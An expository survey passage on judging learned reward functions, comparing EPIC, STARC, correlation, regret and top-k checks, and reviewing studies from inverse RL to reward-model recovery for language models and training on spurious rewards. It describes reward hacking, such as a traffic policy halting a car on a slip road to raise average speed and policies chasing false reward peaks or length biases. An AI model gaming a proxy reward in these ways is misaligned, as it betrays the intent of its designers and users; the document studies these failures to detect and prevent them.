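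The distance between two nontrivial rewards is √(2 − 2c), where c is the cosine similarity of their canonical forms. When both canonical forms average zero, c equals their correlation. A reward of zero everywhere is at distance 1 from the true reward, and √(2 − 2c) exceeds 1 whenever c is below 0.5. A recovered reward with a cosine similarity of 0.3 to the true reward contains some information about it, but by this measure is farther from it than the zero reward is.

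In the example of choosing between A, B and C, canonicalising only means subtracting the average of the three rewards, so c is the Pearson correlation. The last column gives the worst case from the definition of soundness, as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies.

| Recovered reward | c | STARC, Euclidean | STARC, angle | Nearest point | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
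| Scaled copy | 1 | 0 | 0° | 0 | 0% |
| Near miss | 0.91 | 0.42 | 24° | 0.41 | 41% |
| Swapped | 0.29 | 1.19 | 73° | 0.96 | 84% |
| Zero | – | 1 | 90° | 1 | 100% |
| Negated | −1 | 2 | 180° | 1 | 100% |

By Euclidean distance, the swapped reward is worse than a zero reward. But a zero reward permits a move from the best option to the worst, which loses all 10 points. The swapped reward permits a loss of at most 8.4 points, in a move from a policy that picks A 60 percent of the time and B otherwise to one that always picks C. This doesn't contradict the theorems, because the bounds with constants U and L allow distance and worst-case loss to rank two rewards differently.

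Skalse and colleagues also allow the angle between the canonical rewards as a measure, and they place the zero reward at 90 degrees from every other reward. Only rewards that correlate negatively with the true reward are then farther from it than the zero reward is, which seems the more sensible convention for judging a recovered reward against no reward. Under the nearest-point distance, no reward is farther from the true one than zero is, because a bad reward can always be scaled down until it almost vanishes, so this distance cannot distinguish a useless reward from a harmful one.

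If the evaluator uses the same independent distributions for both steps of EPIC, the EPIC distance is half the Euclidean distance, so the zero reward would be 0.5 from the true reward. By that rough standard, the state-action AIRL reward in PointMaze was farther from the true reward than the zero reward was on all three sets of transitions. The state-only AIRL reward was slightly farther than the zero reward on two sets and closer on the third.

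### Different rewards, similar policies

Sanghvi, Usami and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates*, used both EPIC and regret to compare methods from machine learning and economics that infer rewards from demonstrations. One test was Objectworld, a grid containing coloured objects, where the reward depends in a complicated way on the distance to each colour. The methods' rewards had similar regret, but the EPIC distance was much lower for one method, which approximates the expert's long-run values from the observed choices, than for the rest. Sanghvi and colleagues call this a limitation of EPIC, since it may distinguish between rewards that lead to similar optimal policies.

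It does, as Gleave and colleagues intended. Their reply amounts to the swapped-reward case, where the error does no harm until A is removed. By this argument, the method with the low EPIC distance may have recovered more of the true reward than the others, but its advantage would appear only when something in Objectworld changed.

The reply shows that the separated rewards could lead to different policies in other environments, but not that they would under any change an evaluator has reason to expect. Sanghvi and colleagues could have tested this by moving the objects or changing how often the agent slips, computing new optimal policies for each recovered reward, and comparing the regrets. If the method with the lowest EPIC distance had kept its regret low while the others' rose, the difference in EPIC distance would have reflected a real difference between the rewards. If all the regrets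 had stayed similar over a wide range of changes, the objection would stand, at least for anyone who wants the reward only to produce good policies.

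## High correlation with bad policies, low correlation with good ones

When options A, B and C are all available, a policy trained on the near miss picks B and loses 4 of the 10 points, although that reward's correlation with the true one is 0.91. The swapped reward has a correlation of only 0.29, but its policy loses no points. A reward can train a perfect policy even when its correlation with the true reward is negative. For example, a reward that gives A 10, B 0 and C 9.9 has a correlation of −0.11, and its policy still picks A.

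### An average and a maximum

Correlation is computed over every item in the sample, whereas a trained policy depends mostly on which outcomes have the highest recovered reward. How much this difference matters depends on where the recovered reward is wrong.

Suppose 1,000 options have normally distributed true rewards, so the best is about 3.2 standard deviations above the average. One recovered reward adds an independent, normally distributed error to each option's true reward, and has a correlation of 0.90 with the true reward. If we measure both rewards in standard deviations from their averages, an option's expected true reward is 0.90 times its recovered reward. The option with the highest recovered reward therefore has an expected true reward of about 2.9, which is 90 percent of the best possible gain over a random choice.

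A second recovered reward matches the true reward exactly for 999 options but puts the worst option 4 standard deviations above the average. Its correlation is higher, at 0.97, but the policy picks the worst option.

Correlation predicts policy quality well when the errors are small and widespread, but poorly when a few errors are large. Learned rewards often have a few large errors in places the data do not cover, as in the walled grid of McKinney and colleagues.

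Gleave and colleagues designed the Mirage reward to defeat direct comparison. It has this kind of error near one spot behind the wall in PointMaze. The table shows its distance from the true reward by three measures.

| Source of transitions | EPIC | Episode returns | Nearest point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random policy | 0.017 | 0.035 | 0.0007 |
| Expert | 0.00005 | below 0.00001 | 0.006 |
| Mixture of the two | 0.397 | 0.166 | 0.597 |

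On the expert's transitions, Mirage's EPIC distance from the true reward is 0.00005, the same as the estimate for the true reward compared with itself, so the test does not distinguish them. On random transitions, the distance corresponds to a correlation of 0.9994. By this measure, Mirage is closer to the true reward than the network fitted to true labels is. Policies trained on that network were good, but policies trained on Mirage did far worse in both mazes than policies trained on the true reward.

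The mixture exposes the error because the expert's actions take the agent around the wall and the random ones make it stray from the path to the goal. The distance of 0.397 corresponds to a correlation of 0.68 and is close to that of the state-only AIRL reward, which trained similarly bad policies. But the mixture works only because it happens to reach the place where the reward is wrong. It too would miss a false peak in a corner that neither policy visits. Gleave and colleagues acknowledge that any test that treats the reward as a black box, including training a policy on it, provides information only about the transitions that occur during the test.

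EPIC's regret bound does not guarantee low regret here, because the optimal policy for Mirage goes to a place that random and expert policies almost never reach.

### When a low error guarantees low regret

In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Lukas Fluri, Leon Lang and colleagues (2024) study when a reward with low average error on its data can still produce a policy with high regret. The answer depends on whether we fix the data or the error first.

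If we fix data that cover every possible step, a low enough error guarantees low regret. When the agent makes a single choice, a policy that maximizes the recovered reward picks the wrong option only if the errors on that option and on the best one add up to at least the difference between their true rewards. If the rarest option makes up a share p of the data, those errors add at least p times that difference to the average error, so the regret is at most the average error divided by p. With A, B and C equally common, an average error of 0.1 limits the regret to 0.3 points. But if one option makes up only a millionth of the data, the limit is 100,000 points, far above the largest possible regret of 10.

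If we instead fix the error first, then however small it is, a reward with that error can lead to a bad policy on some realistic data. Suppose the steps a bad policy takes make up less than 1 percent of the data in total. We can construct a recovered reward that gives all those steps the highest reward in the task and is correct everywhere else. Its average error is less than 1 percent of the range of true rewards, but it makes the bad policy optimal. This is hard to avoid in large environments. If a thousand bad policies share no steps, the steps of at least one of them make up at most a thousandth of the data.

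These results matter for correlation because a low squared error implies a high correlation. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proves that the correlation is at least 1 − ε if the mean squared error is a fraction ε of the true reward's variance.

A common precaution is to penalise the policy for moving away from a trusted reference policy. Fluri and colleagues show that similar problems remain. The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average logarithm of how much more likely the new policy is than the reference policy to take the actions it takes. With this penalty, the best policy chooses each action with a probability proportional to

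reference probability × exp(recovered reward / β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the reference policy picks A and B about half the time each and C once in a million times, and β is 1. The recovered reward is right about A and B but gives C a value of 30 instead of 0. On data from the reference policy, its average error is only 0.00003, and its correlation with the true reward is 0.9999. But exp(30) is so large that the penalised policy picks C 99.9 percent of the time. A penalty ten times as strong gives the same kind of failure if the recovered value of C is 300, which raises the average error only to 0.0003.

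### Correlation relative to a base policy

Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking using this breakdown of correlation. They start from a base policy, such as an imitation of human drivers. A recovered or handwritten reward counts as a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy has a lower true return than the base policy.

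By this definition, a better base policy leaves less room for errors in the reward. If the base policy chooses at random, it earns 5.33, and optimising the near miss does no harm because it leads to always picking B, which earns 6. But suppose the base policy picks A 80 percent of the time and B and C 10 percent each, for a return of 8.6. The near miss now has a correlation of 0.92 with the true reward, yet optimising it lowers the return to 6.

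Their main theorem gives a lower bound on the true return of any policy that visits only states and actions the base policy sometimes visits. Let r be the correlation, and let σ and σ̂ be the standard deviations of the true and recovered rewards, all measured on the base policy's visits. Then

(true gain / σ) ≥ (1 / r) × [(recovered gain / σ̂) − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

where each gain is the new policy's average reward per step minus the base policy's, with later steps discounted. The chi-squared divergence χ² measures how differently the two policies distribute their visits. For each state and action, we divide the new policy's share of visits by the base policy's, average this ratio over the new policy's visits, and subtract 1.

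The proof starts by standardising both rewards to mean 0 and variance 1 under the base policy. The standardised recovered reward minus r times the standardised true reward then has variance 1 − r². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, switching from one policy to the other changes the average of any quantity by at most its standard deviation times √χ². The recovered gain can therefore exceed r times the true gain by at most √((1 − r²)χ²), and rearranging gives the bound.

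Laidlaw and colleagues propose maximising the recovered return minus λ√χ², with λ = σ̂√(1 − r²). For the near miss and the good base policy, this gives a policy that picks A 88 percent of the time, B 12 percent and C never, and earns about 9.5. The recovered reward scores A and B wrongly but correctly scores C as bad. With the penalty, the policy benefits from the correct score for C without being led astray by the errors on A and B.

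The same penalty prevents the failure in the one-in-a-million example. λ is 0.03 and √χ² is about 1,000 for a policy that always picks C, so the penalty is about 30, which exceeds the apparent gain of 22. The best policy under this penalty picks A more than 99.9 percent of the time. The KL divergence fails here because it grows only with the logarithm of the ratio between the two policies, whereas χ² grows with the ratio itself.

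Laidlaw and colleagues tested these penalties in four environments. Three are the simulations of traffic, pandemic restrictions and insulin that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also used, and the fourth is a small grid where a robot waters tomatoes. The proxies were handwritten rewards that omit something important. In the traffic task, for example, the proxy is the average speed of all cars, while the true reward is higher when the average commute is shorter. Every proxy correlated positively with the true reward over the base policy's steps.

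The table gives the median true return over five seeds, in thousands for traffic and insulin. The third column shows results with the usual KL penalty on differences in actions, and the fourth shows results with the χ² penalty on differences in visited states and actions.

| Task | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | Proxy, KL on actions | Proxy, χ² on visits | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
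| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, all four proxies led to much worse policies than the base policy. In the traffic task, a car controlled by the policy stopped permanently on the slip road. Motorway traffic then moved faster, which raised the average speed, but the cars behind the stopped one never arrived. The correlation no longer held because human drivers almost never do this, so the base policy's data hardly contain it.

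With the χ² penalty, training on the same flawed rewards improved on the base policy in every task. It achieved about 85 percent of the improvement from training on the true reward in the traffic and insulin tasks, but only 11 percent in the pandemic task, probably because good policies there differ a lot from the base policy and the penalty rules them out.

These results are somewhat optimistic because Laidlaw and colleagues report each method at its best penalty strength, which can't be found without the true reward. In the traffic task, a χ² penalty a quarter as strong as the best one gave a return of −54.35, almost as bad as no penalty.

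The insulin results also show why penalising differences in actions can fail. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at every step stays close to the base policy in its actions, but the patient's glucose gradually drifts far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that no penalty of this kind can guarantee an improvement in general. In their counterexample, one action moves the agent permanently from a good state to a bad one. If the base policy takes that action with a probability of 1 percent per step and the new policy with 2 percent, their actions barely differ, but the share of time spent in the good state falls from a half to about a third.

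The bound can also fail to detect a real improvement. For every correlation between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct a task where some policy improves both rewards, yet the bound is never positive for any policy. In such a task, the evaluator cannot certify any improvement, even with a correlation of 0.99. When the correlation is high and the bound is positive, they do show that a particular policy is better than the base policy, which correlation alone cannot show.

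### Nearly correct weights

Some researchers compare the parameters of the two rewards, so they don't have to choose a sample. This is common in work on robots that learn from people, where the reward is usually a weighted sum of known features and the evaluator simulates a user with known weights. In *Do we use the Right Measure?*, Wilde and Alonso-Mora (2023) concluded that neither this approach nor the more common one of measuring return is a reliable measure of how well a robot has learned what the user wants.

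The usual parameter measure is alignment, the cosine of the angle between the two lists of weights. It is 1 when the weights are proportional. If the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance in the sample, alignment equals the Pearson correlation between the rewards, so it has many of the same strengths and weaknesses.

In the simplest example, a robot plans a smooth path to a goal, and the user cares equally about a short path and a gentle one. Two estimates of these weights are wrong by the same amount in opposite directions. The table shows how much worse each estimate's path is than the best path, for two goals.

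| Estimated weights (length, gentleness) | Alignment | Loss, first goal | Loss, second goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.6 | 0.98 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| 0.6, 0.4 | 0.98 | 0.52 | 0 |

Alignment gives both estimates the same score, although the second loses more than six times as much return as the first with the first goal. Measuring return with that goal would favour the first estimate, but the first estimate does worse than the second with the second goal. This happens because a small change in the weights often leaves the planner's best path unchanged, while a slightly larger one makes the planner switch to a completely different path.

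Wilde and Alonso-Mora prove that the loss can be arbitrarily large for any alignment below 1, however close. They also prove that unless a robot performs perfectly in training, there are test tasks where it earns almost none of the available reward.

The first theorem is less damaging to parameter measures than it sounds, because it requires tasks whose features can take arbitrarily large values. Let w be the true weights, w′ the estimated weights, and d the feature totals of the best path under w minus those of the best path under w′. The loss is w·d. Since w′·d cannot be positive, the loss is at most (w − w′)·d, which is at most the length of w − w′ times the length of d. If the features are bounded, a small enough error in the weights therefore guarantees a small loss, just as a low error guarantees low regret when the data cover everything.

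Their experiments show that the relation is loose. They drew 100 random sets of weights, treated some as users and all of them as estimates, and repeated this to get 1,000 combinations of user and task in each of three settings. The first column below gives the average Pearson correlation between alignment and the share of the best possible reward that the robot earned. The second gives the correlation between the shares earned in two different tasks.

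| Setting | Alignment and reward | Reward in training and in testing |
|---|---|---|
| Mobile robot | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| Driving | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| Arm serving drinks | 0.45 | 0.80 |

For individual users and tasks, the correlation between alignment and reward ranged from −0.39 to 0.96. In some cases, estimates with an alignment of about 0.95 led to less than a quarter of the reward, on a scale adjusted to each task. In others, almost any estimate with an alignment above 0.5 was close to optimal, because the task was easy.

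Wilde and Alonso-Mora did not run any learning algorithm, so most of their estimates are much worse than a good algorithm would produce. The averages are therefore weak evidence of how well either measure separates two good estimates. They do suggest that one test task is not enough. Wilde and Alonso-Mora recommend using several, preferably chosen to be as difficult as possible for the estimate being tested.

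### Rewards that train better than the true one

The opposite error is to reject a reward because it does not resemble the true one. A reward can be useful because it differs from the true reward, if the difference offsets the agent's limitations.

In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) distinguished the measure a designer uses to judge an agent from the reward the agent tries to maximise. In animals, reproductive success corresponds to the designer's measure, and pleasure and pain to the reward. They call a reward optimal if it leads a particular agent to do best by the designer's measure. They found that even in simple problems, agents did better by that measure with many different rewards than with the measure itself as their reward.

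Later work by the same group traced this advantage to the agent's limits. *Strong Mitigation*, by Bratman, Singh and colleagues, uses the term "weak mitigation" when a suitable reward makes up for some of the agent's limited computing resources. *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* lists kinds of agents that performed better with good rewards: those that plan only a few steps ahead, those that ignore that they cannot see everything, and those with other wrong assumptions about their environment.

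Suppose a robot can take a path along a cliff for a reward of 10 or a longer path for 6. On the cliff path it falls 20 percent of the time, for a reward of −100, but its model of the world leaves out the possibility of slipping. With the true reward, it takes the cliff path and earns 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12 on average. If the designer lowers the reward for the cliff path to 5, the robot takes the longer path and earns 6. This robot therefore does better with a reward that describes what the designer wants less accurately.

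Canonicalisation would not remove a change like this, because lowering the value of one path changes which policy is best for an agent that knows it cannot slip. A robot with a correct model would take the longer path under the true reward anyway, so the altered reward would give it no benefit. If the robot had better footing, the altered reward would do harm, because the robot would keep avoiding a path that had become safe.

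Language models can search for rewards of this kind automatically. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) describes a system in which GPT-4 reads the source code of a simulated robot task and writes 16 reward functions. The system trains a policy on each, measures how well the policy does the task, and gives GPT-4 the best reward along with statistics from its training. GPT-4 then writes 16 new versions. Five rounds and five restarts produce up to 400 candidate rewards for each task.

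The final rewards did at least as well as expert-written rewards in 24 of 29 tasks, or 83 percent. Ma and colleagues describe this as outperforming the experts, but the figure includes ties. The final rewards achieved this even though the learning algorithm's settings had been chosen to suit the experts' rewards.

On nine of the tasks, most generated rewards had a weak Pearson correlation with the expert's reward, measured over all transitions from a training run. Correlations tended to be lower in harder tasks, and some were negative. One generated reward for turning an object in a robot hand had a correlation of −0.26, but training on it gave a score of 1.45, on a scale where training directly on the task's success measure gives 0 and training on the expert's reward gives 1. Another, for opening a cabinet drawer, had a correlation of −0.30 and a score of 11.98.

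These figures don't show that correlation with the true reward is unimportant. The correlations are between the generated rewards and rewards that experts wrote to help with training, and both may differ from the true measure for good reasons. Ma and colleagues also did not remove shaping before computing the correlations.

The drawer reward is the sum of three terms. Two of them reward the gripper for being near the handle and never exceed 1. The third is exp(20 × opening), which is 1 when the drawer is closed and about 2,400 at the opening that counts as success. Like the true measure, this reward scores an open drawer far higher than a closed one, which is the most important thing to get right. A correlation with the expert's reward over a whole training run can easily miss this, because much of the run may consist of unsuccessful attempts.

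The search also selects rewards for the return they produce with one learning algorithm, so a good return is partly a result of that selection. People who design rewards by hand do much the same. Ma and colleagues cite a survey from *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, in which 92 percent of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners said they design rewards by trial and error, and 89 percent said the results were suboptimal. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* explains that a true measure that gives 1 for success and 0 otherwise is often hard to learn from, so designers replace it with one that gives more frequent feedback. Its subtitle lists overfitting as one of the dangers, since a reward tuned for one algorithm may work badly with another.

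A low correlation with the true reward counts against a recovered reward only if the researchers claim that the recovered reward describes what the demonstrator wants. Even then, they should first check whether reward shaping explains the low correlation.

### Checking the outcomes that a policy will seek

An evaluator can make correlation better reflect the quality of a policy by changing the sample. The most important addition is transitions from a policy trained on the recovered reward, because that policy goes wherever the recovered reward is too high. For the near miss, a sample of only the best choice under each reward contains A and B, which give a correlation of −1. For Mirage, such a sample would include the false peak. When Laidlaw and colleagues plotted the two rewards on the optimised policy's steps, the breakdown in correlation was obvious, with high proxy rewards paired with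 very low true ones.

This sample should supplement a broad one. Under the swapped reward, both optimal policies pick A, so the narrow sample contains only one option and the correlation is undefined. The policy is still optimal, but an evaluator using only this sample would not discover that B and C are in the wrong order.

A second check looks only at the top of the range. Take the k outcomes with the highest recovered reward, find their average true reward, and compare its advantage over the sample average with the advantage of the k truly best outcomes:

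(average of recovered top k − sample average) / (average of true top k − sample average)

All three averages here are of true rewards. With k = 1, the near miss scores 14 percent and the swapped reward scores 100 percent, which matches the quality of their policies. In the example with 1,000 options, the reward with small errors everywhere scores about 90 percent, and the one with a single large error scores −100 percent.

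With k = 10, the reward with the single large error scores 79 percent because nine of the ten options are good, even though the policy would choose the bad one every time. So it makes sense to report several values of k, including 1. The near miss fails mainly because it undervalues A, so the evaluator should also check that the outcomes with the highest true reward have high recovered rewards.

In tasks with many steps, the evaluator should use whole episodes as the outcomes, because a high reward on a single step may not lead to anything good. The evaluator should use discounted returns and a shared starting state, as for the trajectory alignment coefficient. The check still cannot find errors in unsampled episodes, so it works best on episodes from several trained policies.

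Retraining a policy loses one advantage of direct comparison, which is that it needs no training. But comparing rewards on the retrained policy's episodes can explain a low return. Suppose the policy trained on the recovered reward does worse on the task than a policy trained on the true reward. The evaluator can also compute both policies' returns under the *recovered* reward. If the first policy has the higher recovered return, the reward is at fault, because it assigns a higher return to the worse behaviour. If the second policy has the higher recovered return, the optimiser failed to find a policy that was better under the recovered reward, so the low return is not yet evidence against the reward.

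## The same tests on rewards for language models

A language model is also a policy, with the prompt as the state and the response as the action. In most training, the model gets one reward for the whole response, so each prompt is like the choice between A, B and C, but with vastly more options. The reward usually comes from a reward model or an answer checker. A reward model is a neural network that developers train on people's comparisons of responses, so that it can score any response to any prompt. Training a language model on these scores is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. An answer checker is a program that gives 1 if the final answer, such as the solution to a maths problem, is right and 0 if it is wrong.

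Nobody knows the true reward behind people's comparisons, so to build a benchmark, researchers treat a known reward model as the true reward and train a language model on it. An inference algorithm then has to recover that reward from the language model's responses alone. The reward model may describe human preferences badly, but this doesn't matter because the benchmark only tests whether the algorithm can recover it.

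### The starting model as the zero-reward baseline

RLHF begins with a model π₀ that already writes sensible responses, and a KL penalty of strength β keeps the new model close to it. For a response y to a prompt x, with reward R(x, y), the earlier formula for the best policy under this penalty becomes

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(R(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities for each prompt add up to one. With a reward of zero, the exponential is 1 for every response, so the best policy is π₀ itself. The zero-reward baseline is therefore the starting model's score, which researchers can measure without any training.

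The formula also changes which differences between rewards are harmless. Adding a number that depends only on the prompt has no effect, because Z(x) cancels it. But dividing the reward by ten has the same effect as making the penalty ten times as strong. Suppose the starting model picks A, B and C equally often and β is 4. Under the true reward, the best policy picks A 69 percent of the time and gets an average true reward of 8.4. Under the scaled copy, it picks A 37 percent of the time and averages 5.7, barely more than the starting model's 5.3. Before retraining a language model on a recovered reward, an evaluator therefore has to match that reward's scale to the true reward's or adjust β.

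### Recovering five reward models

Solving the formula for the reward gives

R(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

If training reached the optimum, a response's reward depends on how much more likely training made it, apart from a constant for each prompt. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR3*, use this relation to recover rewards. For each prompt, they take one response from the trained model and four from the starting model, and train a separate network to pick out the trained model's response. The network gives each response a score, and the probability that it picks response i is

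exp(Rᵢ) / (exp(R₀) + exp(R₁) + … + exp(R₄))

If the network gives the trained model's response a score of 2 and the others 0, it has a 65 percent chance of picking correctly. The network compares two fixed models, whereas AIRL's classifier has to be updated as the policy changes.

Beigi and colleagues used five existing reward models in turn as the true reward, with a version of Llama-2-7B as the starting model. They first compared the recovered scores directly with the true ones. The fifth column below shows how much the two rewards agree on which responses are in the top 10 percent. They then trained a new policy from the starting model on each recovered reward, using the same settings as the original training. The reward gap is how much less true reward this policy earns than the original trained model. The win rate is how often GPT-4 preferred the new policy's responses to the original's,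 so 50 percent would mean that GPT-4 had no overall preference.

| True reward | Spearman | Pearson | Pairs ordered correctly | Top-10% agreement | Reward gap | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-HH | 0.87 | 0.89 | 86.2% | 91.4% | 0.13 | 48.5% |
| Ultra-RM | 0.89 | 0.91 | 87.8% | 93.2% | 0.06 | 49.2% |
| RM-Safe | 0.86 | 0.88 | 85.5% | 90.8% | 0.16 | 47.8% |
| HelpSteer2 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 87.1% | 92.5% | 0.10 | 48.9% |
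| ArmoRM-8B | 0.81 | 0.86 | 83.8% | 88.9% | 0.26 | 45.8% |
| Published average | 0.865 | 0.885 | 85.8% | 91.1% | 0.14 | 48.0% |

Some of the published averages differ slightly from the means of the rows. Scores assigned at random would order half the pairs correctly and agree on a tenth of the top responses. If both sets of scores were normally distributed, a correlation of 0.885 would give a top-10% agreement of about 67 percent. The reported 91 percent is therefore surprisingly high, which is promising for retraining if it holds up.

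Beigi and colleagues run both tests because a recovered reward can match the true one on average and still train a bad policy, as Mirage does. The two tests agree here, and the reward with the lowest correlations also trained the worst policy.

Another comparison includes the starting model, so we can compute normalised scores. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of responses without a separate reward model. Here each pair contained a response from the trained model, marked as better, and one from the starting model.

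| Policy | True reward | Win rate | KL divergence from the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2.15 | 18.2% | 0.046 |
| Imitation of the original's responses | 3.78 | 38.5% | 0.044 |
| Trained on the recovered reward | 4.41 | 48.1% | 0.024 |
| DPO | 4.52 | 49.6% | 0.018 |
| Original, trained on the true reward | 4.55 | 50.0% | 0 |

Training on the recovered reward achieves (4.41 − 2.15)/(4.55 − 2.15), or 94 percent, of the possible gain in true reward, and the win rates also give 94 percent. The divergence results are less impressive. Beigi and colleagues treat divergences of 0.021 to 0.034 as evidence of minimal change, but the starting model is only 0.046 from the original, so training on the recovered reward closed about half the distance. They also report that the retrained policies stayed within 0.6 points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and maths, but a model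 that had hardly changed from the starting point might have done so too.

Imitation achieves 68 percent of the gain and DPO 99 percent, though neither produces a separate reward function. The direct comparison is therefore the more important test. Beigi and colleagues say they wanted a reward they could take apart and inspect, and were not trying to outperform DPO.

### What response length could explain

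A trivial scorer, such as one that measures only response length, might also have done well in the direct comparison. Many reward models favour long responses, so RLHF can make a model wordier. A network trained to distinguish the trained model's responses from the starting model's could then succeed largely by using length, and its scores would also correlate with the true reward. Episode length caused the same problem in Hopper.

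Beigi and colleagues do not report how well length alone correlates with their true rewards. The nearest evidence is their separate experiment on detecting responses that exploit flaws in a reward model. When the flaw was a preference for long responses, ranking by length alone placed an exploiting response above an ordinary one 79 percent of the time, compared with 88 percent for a score taken from the recovered reward. Length alone therefore gives about three quarters of the recovered reward's improvement over the 50 percent expected from guessing. For two other flaws, simple rules were right only 58 and 63 percent of the time, compared with 91 and 86 percent for the recovered reward.

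A recovered reward should favour length if the true reward does, so the evaluator needs to know what else it contains. A partial correlation gives an estimate. Let r be the correlation between the two rewards, and let a and b be the correlations of length with the true and the recovered reward. With length held fixed, the correlation between the rewards is

(r − ab) / √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

A correlation of 0.885 falls only to 0.85 if a and b are both 0.5, but to 0.39 if both are 0.9. We can't tell from the published figures which case is closer to the truth.

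Beigi and colleagues prove that their method cannot recover the constant added to the reward for each prompt. These constants can distort a correlation computed over responses to many prompts. Subtracting each prompt's average score from both the true and recovered rewards removes the distortion, much as canonicalisation removes potential shaping.

### Other reconstructions

In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) tried to recover rewards from much smaller models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters. The true reward was a classifier that penalised toxic language. They kept the language model's internal representations fixed and trained a single linear layer on top of them to score non-toxic text above toxic text.

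The main measure was how often the recovered reward correctly classified sentences as toxic or not. It was correct 84 percent of the time for the smaller model and 89 percent for the larger. Half of the test sentences were toxic, so guessing would give 50 percent. But this accuracy measures agreement with the sentences' labels, not with the true reward's scores. The recovered rewards were slightly more accurate than the true reward, which would be impossible if accuracy measured agreement with the true reward.

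A simpler experiment compared how the recovered and true rewards ranked sentences that ended in a toxic or a harmless adjective. Kendall's coefficient was 0.40, which is better than it sounds because the true reward gives many sentences the same score. If the true reward has only two values, in equal numbers, the usual tie-corrected coefficient cannot exceed about 0.71.

Joselowitz and colleagues also retrained models on the recovered rewards and reported the starting models' results. The table shows the probability of toxic output (lower is better) on a standard set of prompts. The last row uses rewards recovered from models whose original RLHF training had gone badly.

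| Training | 70 million parameters | 410 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 12.4% | 23.7% |
| True reward | 6.7% | 22.2% |
| Recovered reward | 6.2% | 22.3% |
| Recovered from poor RLHF | 16.5% | 23.6% |

For the smaller model, the recovered reward did at least as well as the true one. For the larger model, the true reward produced an improvement of only 1.5 points, and the recovered reward achieved 91 percent of that. Because this improvement was so small and results varied by about a point between seeds, the experiment with the larger model provides little evidence about the recovered reward.

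Joselowitz and colleagues saved a reward after each of 60 rounds of training. Eight of these classified sentences about equally well, but their scores differed greatly in size. The researchers see this as an advantage because a developer can choose a reward that punishes toxicity more or one that rewards harmless text more. With a fixed KL penalty, though, training on these rewards would produce different policies.

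Some of the same researchers later focused the algorithm on response pairs that the recovered reward misclassifies or scores almost equally (Patel, Bou and colleagues, 2025, *Learning from Failures*). They report better results than earlier methods on several measures. *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) instead infers a probability distribution over rewards, which shows the remaining ambiguity, and then tests the inferred reward by using it for RLHF.

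### Random rewards that improve maths scores

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Spurious Rewards* that training on a reward with no information can greatly improve a model's test scores, although in theory such a reward leaves the starting model as the best policy. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model specialised in maths, and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, of which it solved 49.4 percent before training. An answer checker supplied the true reward, and the other rewards replaced it with something worse. The last two columns give normalised scores, first with the starting model as the baseline and then with the random reward.

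| Response earns 1 if | Gain in points | Score above starting model | Score above random reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| its answer is correct | 29.1 | 100% | 100% |
| it matches the model's most common answer | 27.1 | 93% | 74% |
| it matches a chosen wrong answer | 24.1 | 83% | 35% |
| a coin toss comes up heads | 21.4 | 74% | 0% |
| it puts any answer in a box | 13.8 | 47% | −99% |

A researcher who compared the last of these rewards only with the starting model would report a large success, although random rewards work better. But models from the Llama and OLMo families mostly improved little or got worse with random and incorrect rewards, and Shao and colleagues advise researchers to test new rewards on several model families.

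Random rewards can change a model partly because of how the optimiser works. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples a group of responses to each question. It calculates each response's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the response's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. The advantage determines whether the update makes the response more or less likely. If every response earns the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model doesn't change. If coin flips give four responses rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1, their advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1, so the model changes.

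The coin flip doesn't depend on the response's content, so each response's average advantage is still zero. This suggests that training would make the model drift randomly rather than improve. Shao and colleagues argue that clipping biases this drift in a consistent direction. GRPO usually makes several updates on the same batch of responses. With clipping, it stops raising the probability of a token (a word or piece of a word) once that probability exceeds 1 + ε times its value at the start of the batch, and stops lowering it once it falls below 1 − ε times that value.

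Clipping blocks only updates that would move a token's probability further from its starting value. Above the upper limit, positive advantages have no effect but negative ones still do, so random rewards push the probability down on average. Below the lower limit, they push it up. With ε = 0.2, a token that starts at 0.1 reaches the upper limit at 0.12. For a token that starts at 0.9, the limit would be 1.08, which no probability can reach. Tokens that start this high therefore never get the downward push, and training tends to strengthen what the model already does most often.

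This happened to help Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The model wrote Python code in 65 percent of its responses, although it could not run the code. Of these responses, 61 percent were correct, compared with 28 percent of the rest. Training on random rewards raised the share with code to about 96 percent. If accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, this shift would have added about 10 percentage points to overall accuracy, nearly half the gain.

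Two experiments support this account. When Shao and colleagues removed the effect of clipping in three ways, random rewards no longer reliably improved the model's score, though scores in single runs still rose or fell by chance. When they made the model begin each response with a sentence about using Python, its score rose by 15 points without any training. The same sentence lowered the score of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct by 22 points.

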